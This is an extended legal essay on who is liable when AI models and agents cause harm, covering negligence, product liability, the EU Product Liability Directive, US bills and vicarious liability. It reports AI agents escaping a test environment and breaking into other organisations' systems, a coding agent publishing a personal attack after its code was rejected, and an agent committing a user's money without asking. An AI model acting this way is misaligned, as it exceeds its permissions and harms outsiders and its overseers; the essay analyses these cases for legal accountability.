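The most important gap in product liability may be a developer's internal use of its own models. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that never releases a model but uses it as a sales agent on internet message boards. The agent confirms a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks his brother. The brother has no product liability claim, because the developer distributed nothing, but he can argue that the developer was negligent in deploying the agent. Developers now use their most powerful models internally, and the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment shows that such models can harm outsiders. This advantage of negligence is smaller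 for pumps and plant valves, because companies generally control them with systems they have bought.

Negligence also takes account of benefits to other people. One of Ramakrishnan's main objections to strict liability is that it neglects these benefits. If someone harms himself with a model's answer about doses of a common medicine, the developer is liable for negligence only if its decision to provide such information was unreasonable.

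In practice, negligence can also make developers too cautious, because of mistaken verdicts and legal costs. Ramakrishnan answers that judges can dismiss weak claims early by ruling that there was no duty or that no reasonable jury could find a breach. Early dismissal protects useful models, but it relies heavily on judges understanding them well.

### Fraud by a sales agent, and other harm without a duty

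Ramakrishnan also finds two gaps in negligence. The first appears when an agent does something plainly wrong but causes no physical injury. Suppose a careless developer releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer. If a human salesman did this, the customer could sue him for deceit. But the agent is not a legal person, and the developer neither lied nor meant to deceive anyone. The economic loss rule also bars a negligence claim against the developer.

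Under the economic loss rule, people usually owe no duty to avoid causing others purely financial loss unless they have a special relationship, such as a contract. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money by relying on an audit that accountants had carelessly prepared for a client. The lender could not recover in negligence because it had no special relationship with the accountants. *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927) applied the same principle to careless actions. Someone who had a contract with a steamboat's owner could not recover the money they lost when the dry dock damaged the boat's propeller.

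Under the same rule, if the model opens the wrong valve and the chemical plant shuts for a week, a tyre factory that runs out of rubber generally cannot sue the developer for its lost profits. The man whose agent committed him to a sponsorship in Davos would face the same difficulty if he sued in negligence, and would have to rely on whatever his contract with the developer allowed.

The reason for this harsh rule is that one mistake can cause financial losses to an almost unlimited number of people, and few companies could cover them all. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a stock trader whose escaped parrot seems to make intelligent predictions about the market. Nobody thinks the trader should compensate people who invest on the parrot's advice. The problem is that the law treats the fraudulent sales agent the same way.

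Negligence law leaves a similar gap for emotional harm. A child whom a chatbot draws into sexual conversations may suffer severe distress, but the law protects people from purely emotional injury only in narrow circumstances, and the relationship between a seller and a consumer is seldom enough. In a New Jersey case, vegetarians who unknowingly ate meat in a restaurant's food could not recover for their distress. There is also usually no duty to avoid carelessly imprisoning someone, so a shopper might have no claim against the developer of a security agent that wrongly locked her in a shop.

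Ramakrishnan would solve this with a duty to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. He prefers this to a general duty to avoid financial or emotional harm, which could make a developer liable to users who grieve when it retires an old chatbot, as some did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Under his narrower duty, the customer in the fraud example would still have to prove that the developer was careless, but a court would no longer dismiss the claim for lack of a duty.

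He justifies this duty in several ways. Many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and governments may have regulated less as a result. Most people would probably agree that developers have a strong moral duty here. Victims depend on the developer's care, and the developer made the agent rather than merely hiring it.

The closest precedent he cites is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee responsible. A dissenting judge objected because the loss was purely financial, but the majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known that this employee was likely to commit fraud. The comparison is fairly good when a developer has caught its model deceiving people in its own tests, and weaker when it has not. The decision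 also does not bind courts outside New York.

The proposal would help consumers more than hospital patients, who usually have a bodily injury and so don't need a new duty. Ramakrishnan prefers it to vicarious liability partly because it could also cover others who contributed to the harm, such as a testing firm that missed an agent's tendency to commit fraud.

### Letting the malfunction speak for itself

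The second gap is the cost of proving breach. A tenfold overdose suggests that someone was careless, and with enough time and money the pump patient could probably find out how. But obtaining the developer's records and paying experts might cost more than he can afford, so the developer can offer him a smaller settlement.

Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a malfunction doctrine within negligence. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, the jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. Many states already apply a similar rule in product liability, where an obvious malfunction can be evidence of a defect. Negligence law has a related doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), for accidents that ordinarily happen because someone was careless. In a stronger version of the proposal, the developer would have to prove it took reasonable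 care.

Much depends on what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests several definitions, which would give the pump patient different results:

| A model malfunctions if it ... | Does the tenfold overdose qualify? |
|---|---|
| does something that would be a crime or intentional tort if a human did it | Probably not, because a nurse who made the same mistake would only be careless |
| violates a clear expectation of safety | Yes |
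| acts against its developer's specific intentions | Yes, if the developer meant the model to stay within the normal range |

The first definition suits fraud and encouragement of suicide, but courts would need one of the others for machines that make unintentional mistakes. Even those would not cover every error. If the model set a rate that many doctors would have accepted and the patient still had a bad reaction, there would be no obvious malfunction, and the patient would have to prove carelessness in the usual way.

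One objection to making cases easier to prove is that the public could learn less about AI companies. Plaintiffs who have to prove fault uncover internal documents, and some studies have found that the resulting damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it pays. Ramakrishnan thinks it is unfair to make an injured person bear extra costs for the public's benefit. He also expects plaintiffs to keep looking for evidence of bad conduct because it can increase their damages. The allegations of rushed testing in the Raine suit support that prediction.

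The stronger version of the doctrine suits the pump better, because the developer holds most of the evidence about its own testing. Under either version, though, the patient has to work out whom to sue. A misplaced decimal point in the hospital's drug database could also cause a tenfold overdose, and the developer may then have done nothing wrong. The patient would need the pump's records to show whether the error began with the model or with the information the hospital gave it.

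## Product liability and the meaning of a defective agent

In a product liability case, the jury judges what the developer sold rather than how the developer behaved, which is the test for negligence. This helps plaintiffs who cannot find out how a company trained or tested its model. But they have to show that the model was defective, and a defect in a trained model is harder to define than a physical flaw such as a crack in a bottle.

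Suppose a developer sells a model to a chemical plant to control its valves. Without an operator's approval, the model opens a drain valve on a tank that is still under pressure, and toxic gas damages the lungs of a girl who lives next door. Her family sues the developer.

### Three kinds of defect

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle from a sound batch. The maker is liable no matter how careful it was. Software rarely has such defects because its copies are normally identical, though the plant might have received a corrupted file. The family could make the bolder argument that, if the developer's specification said the drain must stay shut under pressure, a model that opens it has departed from the design. The developer would answer that every copy behaves this way, so any fault lies in the design itself. That answer seems right,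 and it leaves the family to prove a design defect, which is harder.

A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable warnings or instructions about a foreseeable risk. If the developer's tests had shown that the model misbehaved when a pressure sensor failed, the developer should have told the plant. But the family has to show that the plant would have acted on the warning, which the girl could not have used to protect herself.

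A design defect makes the whole product line unsafe, and most suits over agents will probably allege one. US courts use two main tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the design's risks against its benefits, and the main dispute is usually whether the maker could have adopted a reasonable alternative design.

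The consumer expectations test works for gross failures, since no buyer expects a controller to release toxic gas, but it gives a jury less help with subtle ones. Operators at Yokkaichi, for example, asked to stop their model at moments when it was working well. The test also favours the buyer's point of view. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), which Ramakrishnan cites, a third party made a weapon from fertiliser and hurt someone with it. A federal appeals court rejected the claim against the manufacturer because the fertiliser was no less safe than a farmer would expect. In the valve case the plant is the consumer, and the girl had no expectations about its software. California has let bystanders bring product claims since 1969, but that right does not mean a product is judged by whether it is safe for them.

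The risk-utility test suits her better, though states differ on who has to prove what. Under California's standard jury instruction, the family only has to show that the design was a substantial factor in the harm. The developer then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how severe and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and that design's cost and disadvantages. In many other states, the family has to propose the safer design itself.

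### What a safer agent would look like

The family could propose different training, narrower permissions, a required approval or a monitor. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, the model makes 35,040 adjustments a year. If one in a million opens the drain dangerously and each release causes $20 million of harm, the expected harm is about $700,000 a year. The table compares four alternatives, again with invented figures.

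| Alternative design | Yearly cost | Dangerous openings prevented | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training on rare faults | $250,000 | 30% | $210,000 |
| A fixed limit that keeps the drain shut under pressure | $70,000 | 80% | $560,000 |
| Operator approval for every adjustment | $300,000 | 40% | $280,000 |
| A separate monitor that can block commands | $150,000 | 70% | $490,000 |

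The fixed limit is the family's best choice, because it costs $70,000 and prevents $560,000 of harm. The monitor would also pass the test if the developer had installed nothing else. Once the limit is in place, only $140,000 of expected harm remains. If the monitor prevented 70% of that, it would avoid $98,000 of harm at a cost of $150,000, so a model with the limit but no monitor would not be defective.

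Requiring approval for every adjustment narrowly fails because of the assumption that operators approving 35,040 changes a year, nearly all of them harmless, would miss most of the dangerous ones. Requiring approval only for opening the drain might produce a few hundred requests a year. That would cost far less, and the operators would probably check each request more carefully.

The alternatives also differ in how easily the family can prove they would have worked. An expert can replay the log and show that a fixed limit would have blocked this command, but nobody can say with the same confidence what the model would have done after different training.

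Ramakrishnan thinks this exposes a deeper problem with the word "design". Developers find a model's weights through an automated search rather than choosing them one by one. A developer's standing instructions to a model are a design choice, but a dangerous tendency that nobody noticed is not one in any ordinary sense. If the complaint is that the developer tested too little, asking the jury about an alternative design is an indirect way to raise it. The law professor Catherine Sharkey, a prominent defender of product liability for AI, has replied that choices about training data and testing can be evidence in a product case too.

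Their disagreement matters less for the valve than for a chatbot. Permissions, limits, approval steps and monitors are conventional engineering around the model, and someone has to choose them before a model can control a valve. This should make design claims easier over actions than over conversation. The advantage shrinks with general-purpose agents, which are useful largely because they can browse, run code and use many other programs. Taking those permissions away may reduce an agent's usefulness more than it reduces harm.

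### A system that errs less often than people

If the plant's operators used to open the drain dangerously five times in a million adjustments, the developer could argue that a model that does so once in a million cannot be defective.

Under the risk-utility test, that record counts as a benefit of the model, but courts compare the model with a safer version of the same product. If a $70,000 limit would have kept the drain shut, the fact that people used to do worse is no defence. If no feasible change would have prevented the release, the family loses in a state that requires an alternative design. Courts sometimes waive that requirement for manifestly unreasonable products, but Ramakrishnan notes that they reserve this for products with very little social value, and a controller that cuts accidents by 80% clearly has more value than that.

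When a careless operator opened the drain, the neighbours could sue the plant as the operator's employer. After the change, they face fewer releases but may have no claim when one happens. On these figures, the safer system would still be economic if the developer or the plant had to pay for the remaining releases. The model causes $700,000 of expected harm a year, compared with $3.5 million for the operators, so the plant would still save money if it had been paying for its operators' mistakes.

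The family could also rely on the product liability version of the malfunction doctrine. A jury could infer a defect from the release itself, because a sound controller does not ordinarily drain a pressurised tank. The developer could still cite the average error rate in response, but it would not be a complete defence.

### Whether software is a product in the United States

The defect tests apply only if the law treats the model as a product, and the US decisions that Ramakrishnan collects are divided. A Missouri appeals court held in *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025) that a ride-hailing app is a product. In 2023, a federal court in California accepted that some design features of social media platforms could be products or parts of products. That year, a California state court decided that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims against them continue. The ruling in *Garcia* treated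 a chatbot app as a product for some purposes. Few of these decisions bind other courts, and none concerns a system that controls machinery.

The developer of a valve controller would find it harder than a social media company to argue that its software is not a product, because the developer sells a technical tool for a specific industrial job, much as Jeppesen sold charts for landing planes. If the software is a product, the family can bring another kind of claim and sue more defendants. Product liability extends to everyone in the commercial chain of distribution, so a company that resold the controller to the plant would be liable too.

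### What product liability leaves out

Ramakrishnan objects that product liability requires a commercial sale or distribution, and that requirement could matter in a plant too. If the plant's own engineers had trained the valve model, the girl would have no product claim in the United States, although she would have one if an outside company had supplied the same model. Courts have extended the rule to leases, as California's highest court did in *Price v. Shell Oil* (1970), but the defendants in such cases were still supplying products to others commercially.

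Ramakrishnan also objects that product liability focuses on the finished product rather than on what people do around it. If the developer's staff watch the valve model remotely and an employee misses an alert an hour before the release, the model's design may be fine, and the complaint is about the employee. If a second AI model missed the alert, the outcome could depend on how the developer had connected the two systems. A monitor that is physically separate, watches all the developer's models and never sends anything back to them might not count as part of the product the developer sold. In a negligence case, a jury could simply consider whether the monitoring was careful enough.

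The family can usually bring both claims, but losing one may damage the other. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California court said that jurors who found a vehicle's design sound could not also find the company negligent in designing it. Ramakrishnan is nevertheless open to some form of strict product liability for AI, particularly for egregious behaviour that strongly suggests carelessness. He argues that it can supplement negligence but not replace it.

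### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product. The directive replaces one from 1985 and makes manufacturers liable, without proof of fault, when defective products cause certain kinds of damage. Its recitals, or explanatory paragraphs, list AI systems as software, treat their developers as manufacturers and apply the rules whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud (European Parliament and Council, *Directive on liability for defective products*, 2024).

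The directive does not treat information as a product, so it does not cover the contents of an e-book, and the foragers in *Winter* would have had no better claim under it. The directive clearly covers a model that opens a valve. A model that tells a nurse the wrong infusion rate is harder to classify, because the program is a product but the rate is arguably information.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectations test, but the standard is what the public at large may expect, so it does not matter that the girl never bought anything. She does not have to propose an alternative design either, though a feasible one would help her. The European Parliament and Council also expect manufacturers to anticipate that someone operating machinery may lose concentration, so a manufacturer would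 find it difficult to rely on an approval button that tired operators will predictably click.

**Learning and updates.** Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose that defence for software they still control, including software they can update. If the developer's March update made the model misread a pressure sensor, the developer could not defend itself by showing that the version sold in January was sound. It also loses the defence if it failed to supply an update needed for safety, but it is not responsible if the plant neglected to install one.

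A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. If continued learning substantially changes the product, it counts as newly marketed, and the general ten-year limit on claims restarts. A plant that substantially changed the model outside the developer's control and then put it to use would become the manufacturer.

**Proof.** The girl still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protects trade secrets. The developer may have to compile new documents and make them easy to understand.

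The court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. A product without legally required logging counts as breaking such a rule, which gives developers a reason to keep records. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use as an obvious malfunction, and draining a pressurised tank seems comparable.

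For less obvious failures, if the complexity of the technology would make proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the girl only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her injury. She does not have to explain how the model works. The developer can rebut all these presumptions. The rules are close to the stronger malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan considers for US negligence law, except that the developer has to disprove the defect rather than just show that it took care.

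Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death or injury, damaged property, or lost data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used professionally, so the plant could not recover the cost of a spoiled batch. It also excludes purely financial loss. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries but not for money the agent loses. The man whose agent bought a sponsorship in Davos would have to rely on other law.

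If the plant had carelessly disabled an alarm, the developer would still owe the girl the full amount, though national law might let the developer recover part of it from the plant. Neither contracts nor national caps can limit what she receives. If the controller contains another company's defective model, she can sue both companies. The model's supplier is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the controller's design or the controller company's instructions. This defence may reassure developers of general-purpose models, who might otherwise leave the market, as the suppliers of implant materials did.

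A developer has a defence if it proves that, while the product was within its control, scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the developer knew. The defence is weak if a simulation with a failed sensor would have exposed the fault. It is much stronger for a rare action that no known testing method could find, and a fully strict rule would differ most from negligence in such cases.

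The directive also covers some systems that nobody sells. A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, and using it commercially for the first time counts as putting it into service. A German plant that trained its own valve model could therefore be liable just as an outside developer could, which closes much of the gap that Ramakrishnan finds in US law. If the model causes harm during testing, the developer can defend itself by proving that it had neither marketed the model nor put it into service. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is responsible for its defects.

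### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The directive applies to products that companies market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the 1985 directive covers only products from before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product first sold that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* fixed this by moving the date. A valve model installed earlier stays under the old rules, at least until an update or further learning changes it substantially.

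Each member state has to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many are late. Less than four months before the deadline, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps and five had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament scheduled a vote for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the bill has since passed (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, press release, 2026). The German rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). As of 4 December, the Austrian government had not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

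The delay matters because a directive generally does not bind private companies until national law implements it. A claimant in Austria might temporarily have a weaker case than one in Germany over the same model. Some differences will be permanent. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed making it easier to presume a defect, which may conflict with the directive's requirement that national rules be neither stricter nor weaker than its own.

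A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault, including claims against deployers. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants them to cover testing and development. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU's AI Act is already a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly regulates companies and does not give the injured girl damages. The product directive leaves her to rely on national law if she wants to sue the plant for careless supervision, or if a model hurts her during a test. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*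 (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the Parliament, discusses the withdrawn directive and favours a renewed European approach.

### Two American bills

In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have proposed the AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*, 2025), a federal product liability law for AI. It would let injured people sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or breach of an express warranty. They could also sue over a defective and unreasonably dangerous system even if the developer had taken all possible care.

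A claimant alleging careless design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. A court could infer a defect from the type of accident, and breaking a relevant safety rule would establish one. The bill does not clearly impose the alternative-design requirement on the claim that needs no proof of carelessness. If courts do not require an alternative for that claim, the girl might recover for a rare error that no known design would have prevented. They might equally decide that such a system is not unreasonably dangerous, in which case the bill would add little for her.

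Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* defines an AI system broadly enough to include both software that makes recommendations and software that acts. The bill therefore applies the same rules to a model that suggests a valve setting and a model that opens the valve. Its definition of a developer also includes companies that build AI for their own use, but its defect tests refer to the time of "sale or distribution", so it is unclear whether they cover in-house systems.

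The bill is lenient toward deployers. The plant would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the model or intentionally misused it, or if the developer was insolvent or out of reach. Carelessly setting the limits too wide might not meet any of these conditions. The family could still try an ordinary negligence claim, since the bill displaces state law only where the two conflict.

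The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill for state legislatures, drafted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. It would classify frontier AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, and rule out the defence that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

Its most useful idea for agents is that the controls a model needs depend on how independently it works:

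- Models that work interactively with a person should support approval of each action or output.
- Models that work under supervision should allow people to watch and intervene in real time.
- Models that run by themselves within a bounded area should have limits set in advance, continued monitoring and a way to stop them.

A court would consider whether people could use these controls under realistic conditions. A button that operators had no time to decide whether to press would not by itself protect the developer from liability. The bill also makes testing, security and incident response relevant to whether a model is defective, which partly answers Ramakrishnan's complaint that product liability neglects process. Developers would have to keep records for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them.

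The proposal is a poor fit for the valve case, however. It excludes models built and used only for one well-defined task in a constrained environment, such as the controller at Yokkaichi. It would apply to a general-purpose agent that ran the plant, but its rules on contracts could then cause trouble. The plant could not validly agree to reimburse the developer for this liability, even for an error in the plant's own data, although courts could still divide the cost according to each company's contribution. Without such an agreement, a developer may choose not to supply plants.

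### Different rules for different uses

The federal bill would put nearly all AI under one liability law. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey argue that a single rule would usually be unworkable, whether it treated all AI as a product, treated it all as a service under negligence law, or gave it all Section 230-style immunity. They would choose between negligence, product liability, strict liability and special legislation depending on how the AI is used and the type of harm. Abraham had earlier doubted that negligence law could handle self-driving cars. He and Sharkey now think courts can deal with opaque AI mostly through existing standards, because these concern whether conduct was reasonable or a design was safe, not what the software was "thinking".

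Their approach suits the cases here. The girl could bring a product claim against the company that sold the valve controller, and a negligence claim if its employees monitored the plant badly. A person whom a chatbot falsely called a criminal would sue for defamation. If all three had to be product liability claims, a court would have to identify a defective design even where the complaint was about an employee's conduct or a false statement.

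Abraham and Sharkey acknowledge that courts may find this hard to sustain, since the common law has moved for centuries towards more uniform standards of care. Developers can also object that the same model may answer questions in one program and open valves in another, so they may not know in advance which rules will apply. Courts can reduce that uncertainty by looking at what each company sold the system to do. A company that sells software to run valves knows that its product can release gas, even if another company uses the same model to write poems.

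## Who answers when an agent does harm nobody ordered

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems, although nobody had told them to. This kind of harm differs from that caused by a controller that opens the wrong valve while doing the job somebody bought it to do.

### The 2026 intrusions

The best-known victim is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 21 July OpenAI reported that its agents had attacked the company after escaping a supposedly isolated test environment. Several models took part, including GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). In a follow-up investigation, METR found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had carried out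 the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

Other disclosures followed. In September, a US senator named targets including the US Commerce and Education Departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Australian government, and several companies and universities, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) writes that models from Anthropic, Meta and Google, as well as OpenAI, had carried out such hacks, and that the incidents seemed routine by early October.

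Victims of intrusions like these mostly lose money and staff time, so the economic loss rule would block most of their negligence claims. An agent that disabled a hospital's network could also injure patients, whose claims the rule would not block.

### Why the main hacking law fits badly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, but prosecutors have to prove a guilty mind. Justice Department policy requires them to be ready to show that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised.

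If an OpenAI employee had done what the agents did, it would be easy to say who should answer for it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the Senate that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts, they would read something like an indictment with a confession attached. But no employee ordered or suggested the attack, and a prosecutor cannot charge the agents that carried it out because they are not legal persons.

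Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not rely on the Act in its current form. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, thought a case was more plausible. He thought that only the first company could say it didn't know its agents might do this, and that after several incidents the next company could hardly be unaware of the risk.

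Kajunju is right that developers now know about the risk. But knowing that one test in a thousand may end in a break-in looks more like recklessness than like knowledge of a particular break-in. The Act punishes people who recklessly damage a computer, but only if they accessed it intentionally. Ayres and Balkin's proposal to presume that software intends the foreseeable results of its actions could supply that intent in a civil case. The presumption is much harder to defend in a criminal case, where someone might go to prison for an intent that nobody had.

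Victims who sue under the Act run into the same problem, because it allows civil claims only over a violation and expressly excludes claims for negligently designed software. Hugging Face would probably do better under state tort law, where carelessness is enough, if it could overcome the economic loss rule.

### Blaming the software

A company might also argue that the agent alone is responsible. Air Canada came close to arguing this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced bereavement fares. According to its answer, a traveller could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow applications after the trip, so Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

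Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and awarded Moffatt about C$650 for negligent misrepresentation.

The ruling does not bind any court, and it concerned words rather than actions. Moffatt could also recover a purely financial loss because the airline owed its customer a duty of care in what it said. A company whose systems an agent breaks into usually has no such relationship to rely on. Still, the tribunal readily rejected the idea that a business can avoid responsibility for a program it offers to the public.

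California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, similarly rules out an AI system's autonomy as a standalone defence. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was at fault.

Under those exceptions, a pump developer can still argue that nobody could have predicted what the model did, which is nearly the same defence in different words. How well it works depends on how precisely the developer must have foreseen the harm. The legal scholar Lior, whom Yao cites, argues that it should be enough to foresee that models sometimes fail in this general way. Yao accepts that this can establish a duty of care, but thinks it does little to help divide fault among several parties.

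### Treating the agent like an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for harm an employee does at work, even if the employer didn't intend the harm and chose and supervised the employee carefully. If a company were liable for its AI agents in the same way, a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent could recover the money without proving that anyone at the company was careless.

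Employers aren't liable for every accident their employees cause, however. Suppose a delivery driver goes a few streets out of the way for coffee and hits a cyclist. Courts call this small departure a detour, and the employer usually still has to pay. If the driver instead takes the van to another city for a weekend with friends, that is a frolic, and the driver alone is liable for any accident on the trip.

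The attack on Hugging Face looks like a frolic, since it went far beyond the test OpenAI had set. A victim can sue a driver who goes on a frolic, but an agent has no assets, so applying the rule mechanically would excuse the company when its agent had strayed furthest. A court could avoid this result because the agents were still pursuing the goal of the test, and employers are sometimes liable for acts they have forbidden if the employee did them to get the job done.

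Ramakrishnan raises a more basic objection. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee committed a tort, and a court judges negligence by comparing the employee's conduct with that of a reasonable person. There is no equivalent human standard for judging whether an AI was negligent.

In the case of the tenfold overdose, a court could ask whether a careful nurse would have set that rate, and she clearly would not. But by that test, the model would be negligent whenever it made a mistake that a careful nurse would have avoided, even if it made far fewer mistakes overall than nurses do. It would also be blameless for mistakes that no nurse could avoid but a well-built machine easily could. Comparing the model with other AI systems would be no better, because the court would then be deciding whether the developer had built it well, as in an ordinary negligence or product case.

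Ayres and Balkin argue that replacing a person with an AI should not lower the duty of care. This principle supports the comparison with a nurse, at least where the model has taken over a nurse's work. It gives little guidance on work that no person did before, such as the valve movements at Yokkaichi that the operators had never considered. Fraud and break-ins are easier to judge, since a court can ask whether a person who did the same thing would have committed a tort.

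It is also unclear who the employer would be. The hospital decides which patients the model treats and what limits apply, much as an employer gives instructions, but only the developer can retrain the model.

### Tools, joint plans and drift

Yao proposes to settle such questions by following the interaction step by step and finding where the agent departed from the task its user had authorised. The idea comes partly from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argues that people act together when each person's plans depend on the other's and both adjust as they go. Yao doesn't believe today's AI systems share plans in this sense, but they behave as though they did, and users respond by trusting them and checking less.

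The framework has three types of interaction, and the simplest is the pure tool, where a person controls every step. Yao's examples include calculators and search engines. A nurse is using a tool when she enters a patient's weight into a dose calculator, reads off a rate and sets the pump herself. The error is hers if she typed the weight wrongly, but if the calculator used the wrong formula, the ordinary rules on defects and warnings apply to its maker.

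In collaborative planning, the person and the AI each contribute part of the plan. The man who wanted to speak at Davos chose the goal, and his agent worked out how to reach it. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, where liability depends largely on who controlled how the work was done. The agent had his permission to approach people connected with the event, but it agreed to the sponsorship without asking him. When he said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

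Yao's test is whether the sponsorship was part of a plan he shared with the agent or something the agent chose without consulting him. His instructions suggest the agent chose it alone, which strengthens a claim against whoever built an agent that could commit money without asking. If he had told it to do whatever it took, his case would be much weaker.

In other cases, the AI makes the plan and a person carries it out. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief containing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed. For such cases, Yao turns to professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation. The lawyers had a duty to check the decisions, just as a nurse has a duty to check an infusion rate taken from a screen.

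The last type is autonomous drift, in which an agent changes its intermediate goals or takes steps without confirming them with the user. Yao's main example is a companion chatbot, modelled on the allegations in *Garcia*, that gradually begins to encourage self-harm although nobody asked it to. Yao matches drift with the employee's frolic and with strict product liability. Product liability is important here because it may make the developer liable for actions that the user never endorsed and is therefore not responsible for.

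A single incident can involve more than one type. In February 2026 the maintainer of a software project reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after the project rejected its code. The agent's operator had let it find bugs, respond to people and write blog posts, with minimal instructions and no review before publication. Yao treats the original delegation as collaborative planning. Writing the attack looks more like drift, but an operator who authorises a blog and never reads it still bears some blame.

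The framework deals better with an agent that leaves its task than with one that does its task badly. The pump model that gives the right patient a tenfold dose is still doing its assigned task. If a court called this drift because nobody confirmed the change, every change an autonomous pump makes would also count as drift, including the correct ones. The patient also had no part in the plan and should not lose a claim because of how the hospital worded its instructions.

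Yao's proposed standard for developers is more useful here. A reasonable agent would check its actions against its constraints, disclose its uncertainty, confirm its understanding with the user as it worked, and keep a log that investigators could use. The check against constraints would have been enough for the pump, since ten times the usual rate is outside any sensible limit.

### Making agents identifiable

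Tracing an agent's steps requires knowing which agent took them. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household that lets an AI assistant improve its internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can trace the one that apparently approved the arrangement.

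Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects each action to a responsible human, much as banks must identify their customers. "Thick" identification picks out the agents themselves, as lasting units with consistent goals. They think the law will need both, because people will not always be able to control agents that run for long periods with little supervision. In their view, penalties that set back a competent agent's own goals would lead it to avoid harmful acts, but only if they reached the right agent.

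One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a corporation that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be a defendant in court. An AI manager would hold a secure digital certificate and pass limited permissions to other agents, and no act would count as the A-corp's without that certificate. Since agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, the managers would have good reason to keep control away from agents with different goals. A-corps that failed to keep control would waste their resources and disappear. The survivors would behave like coherent units and take precautions to avoid paying damages.

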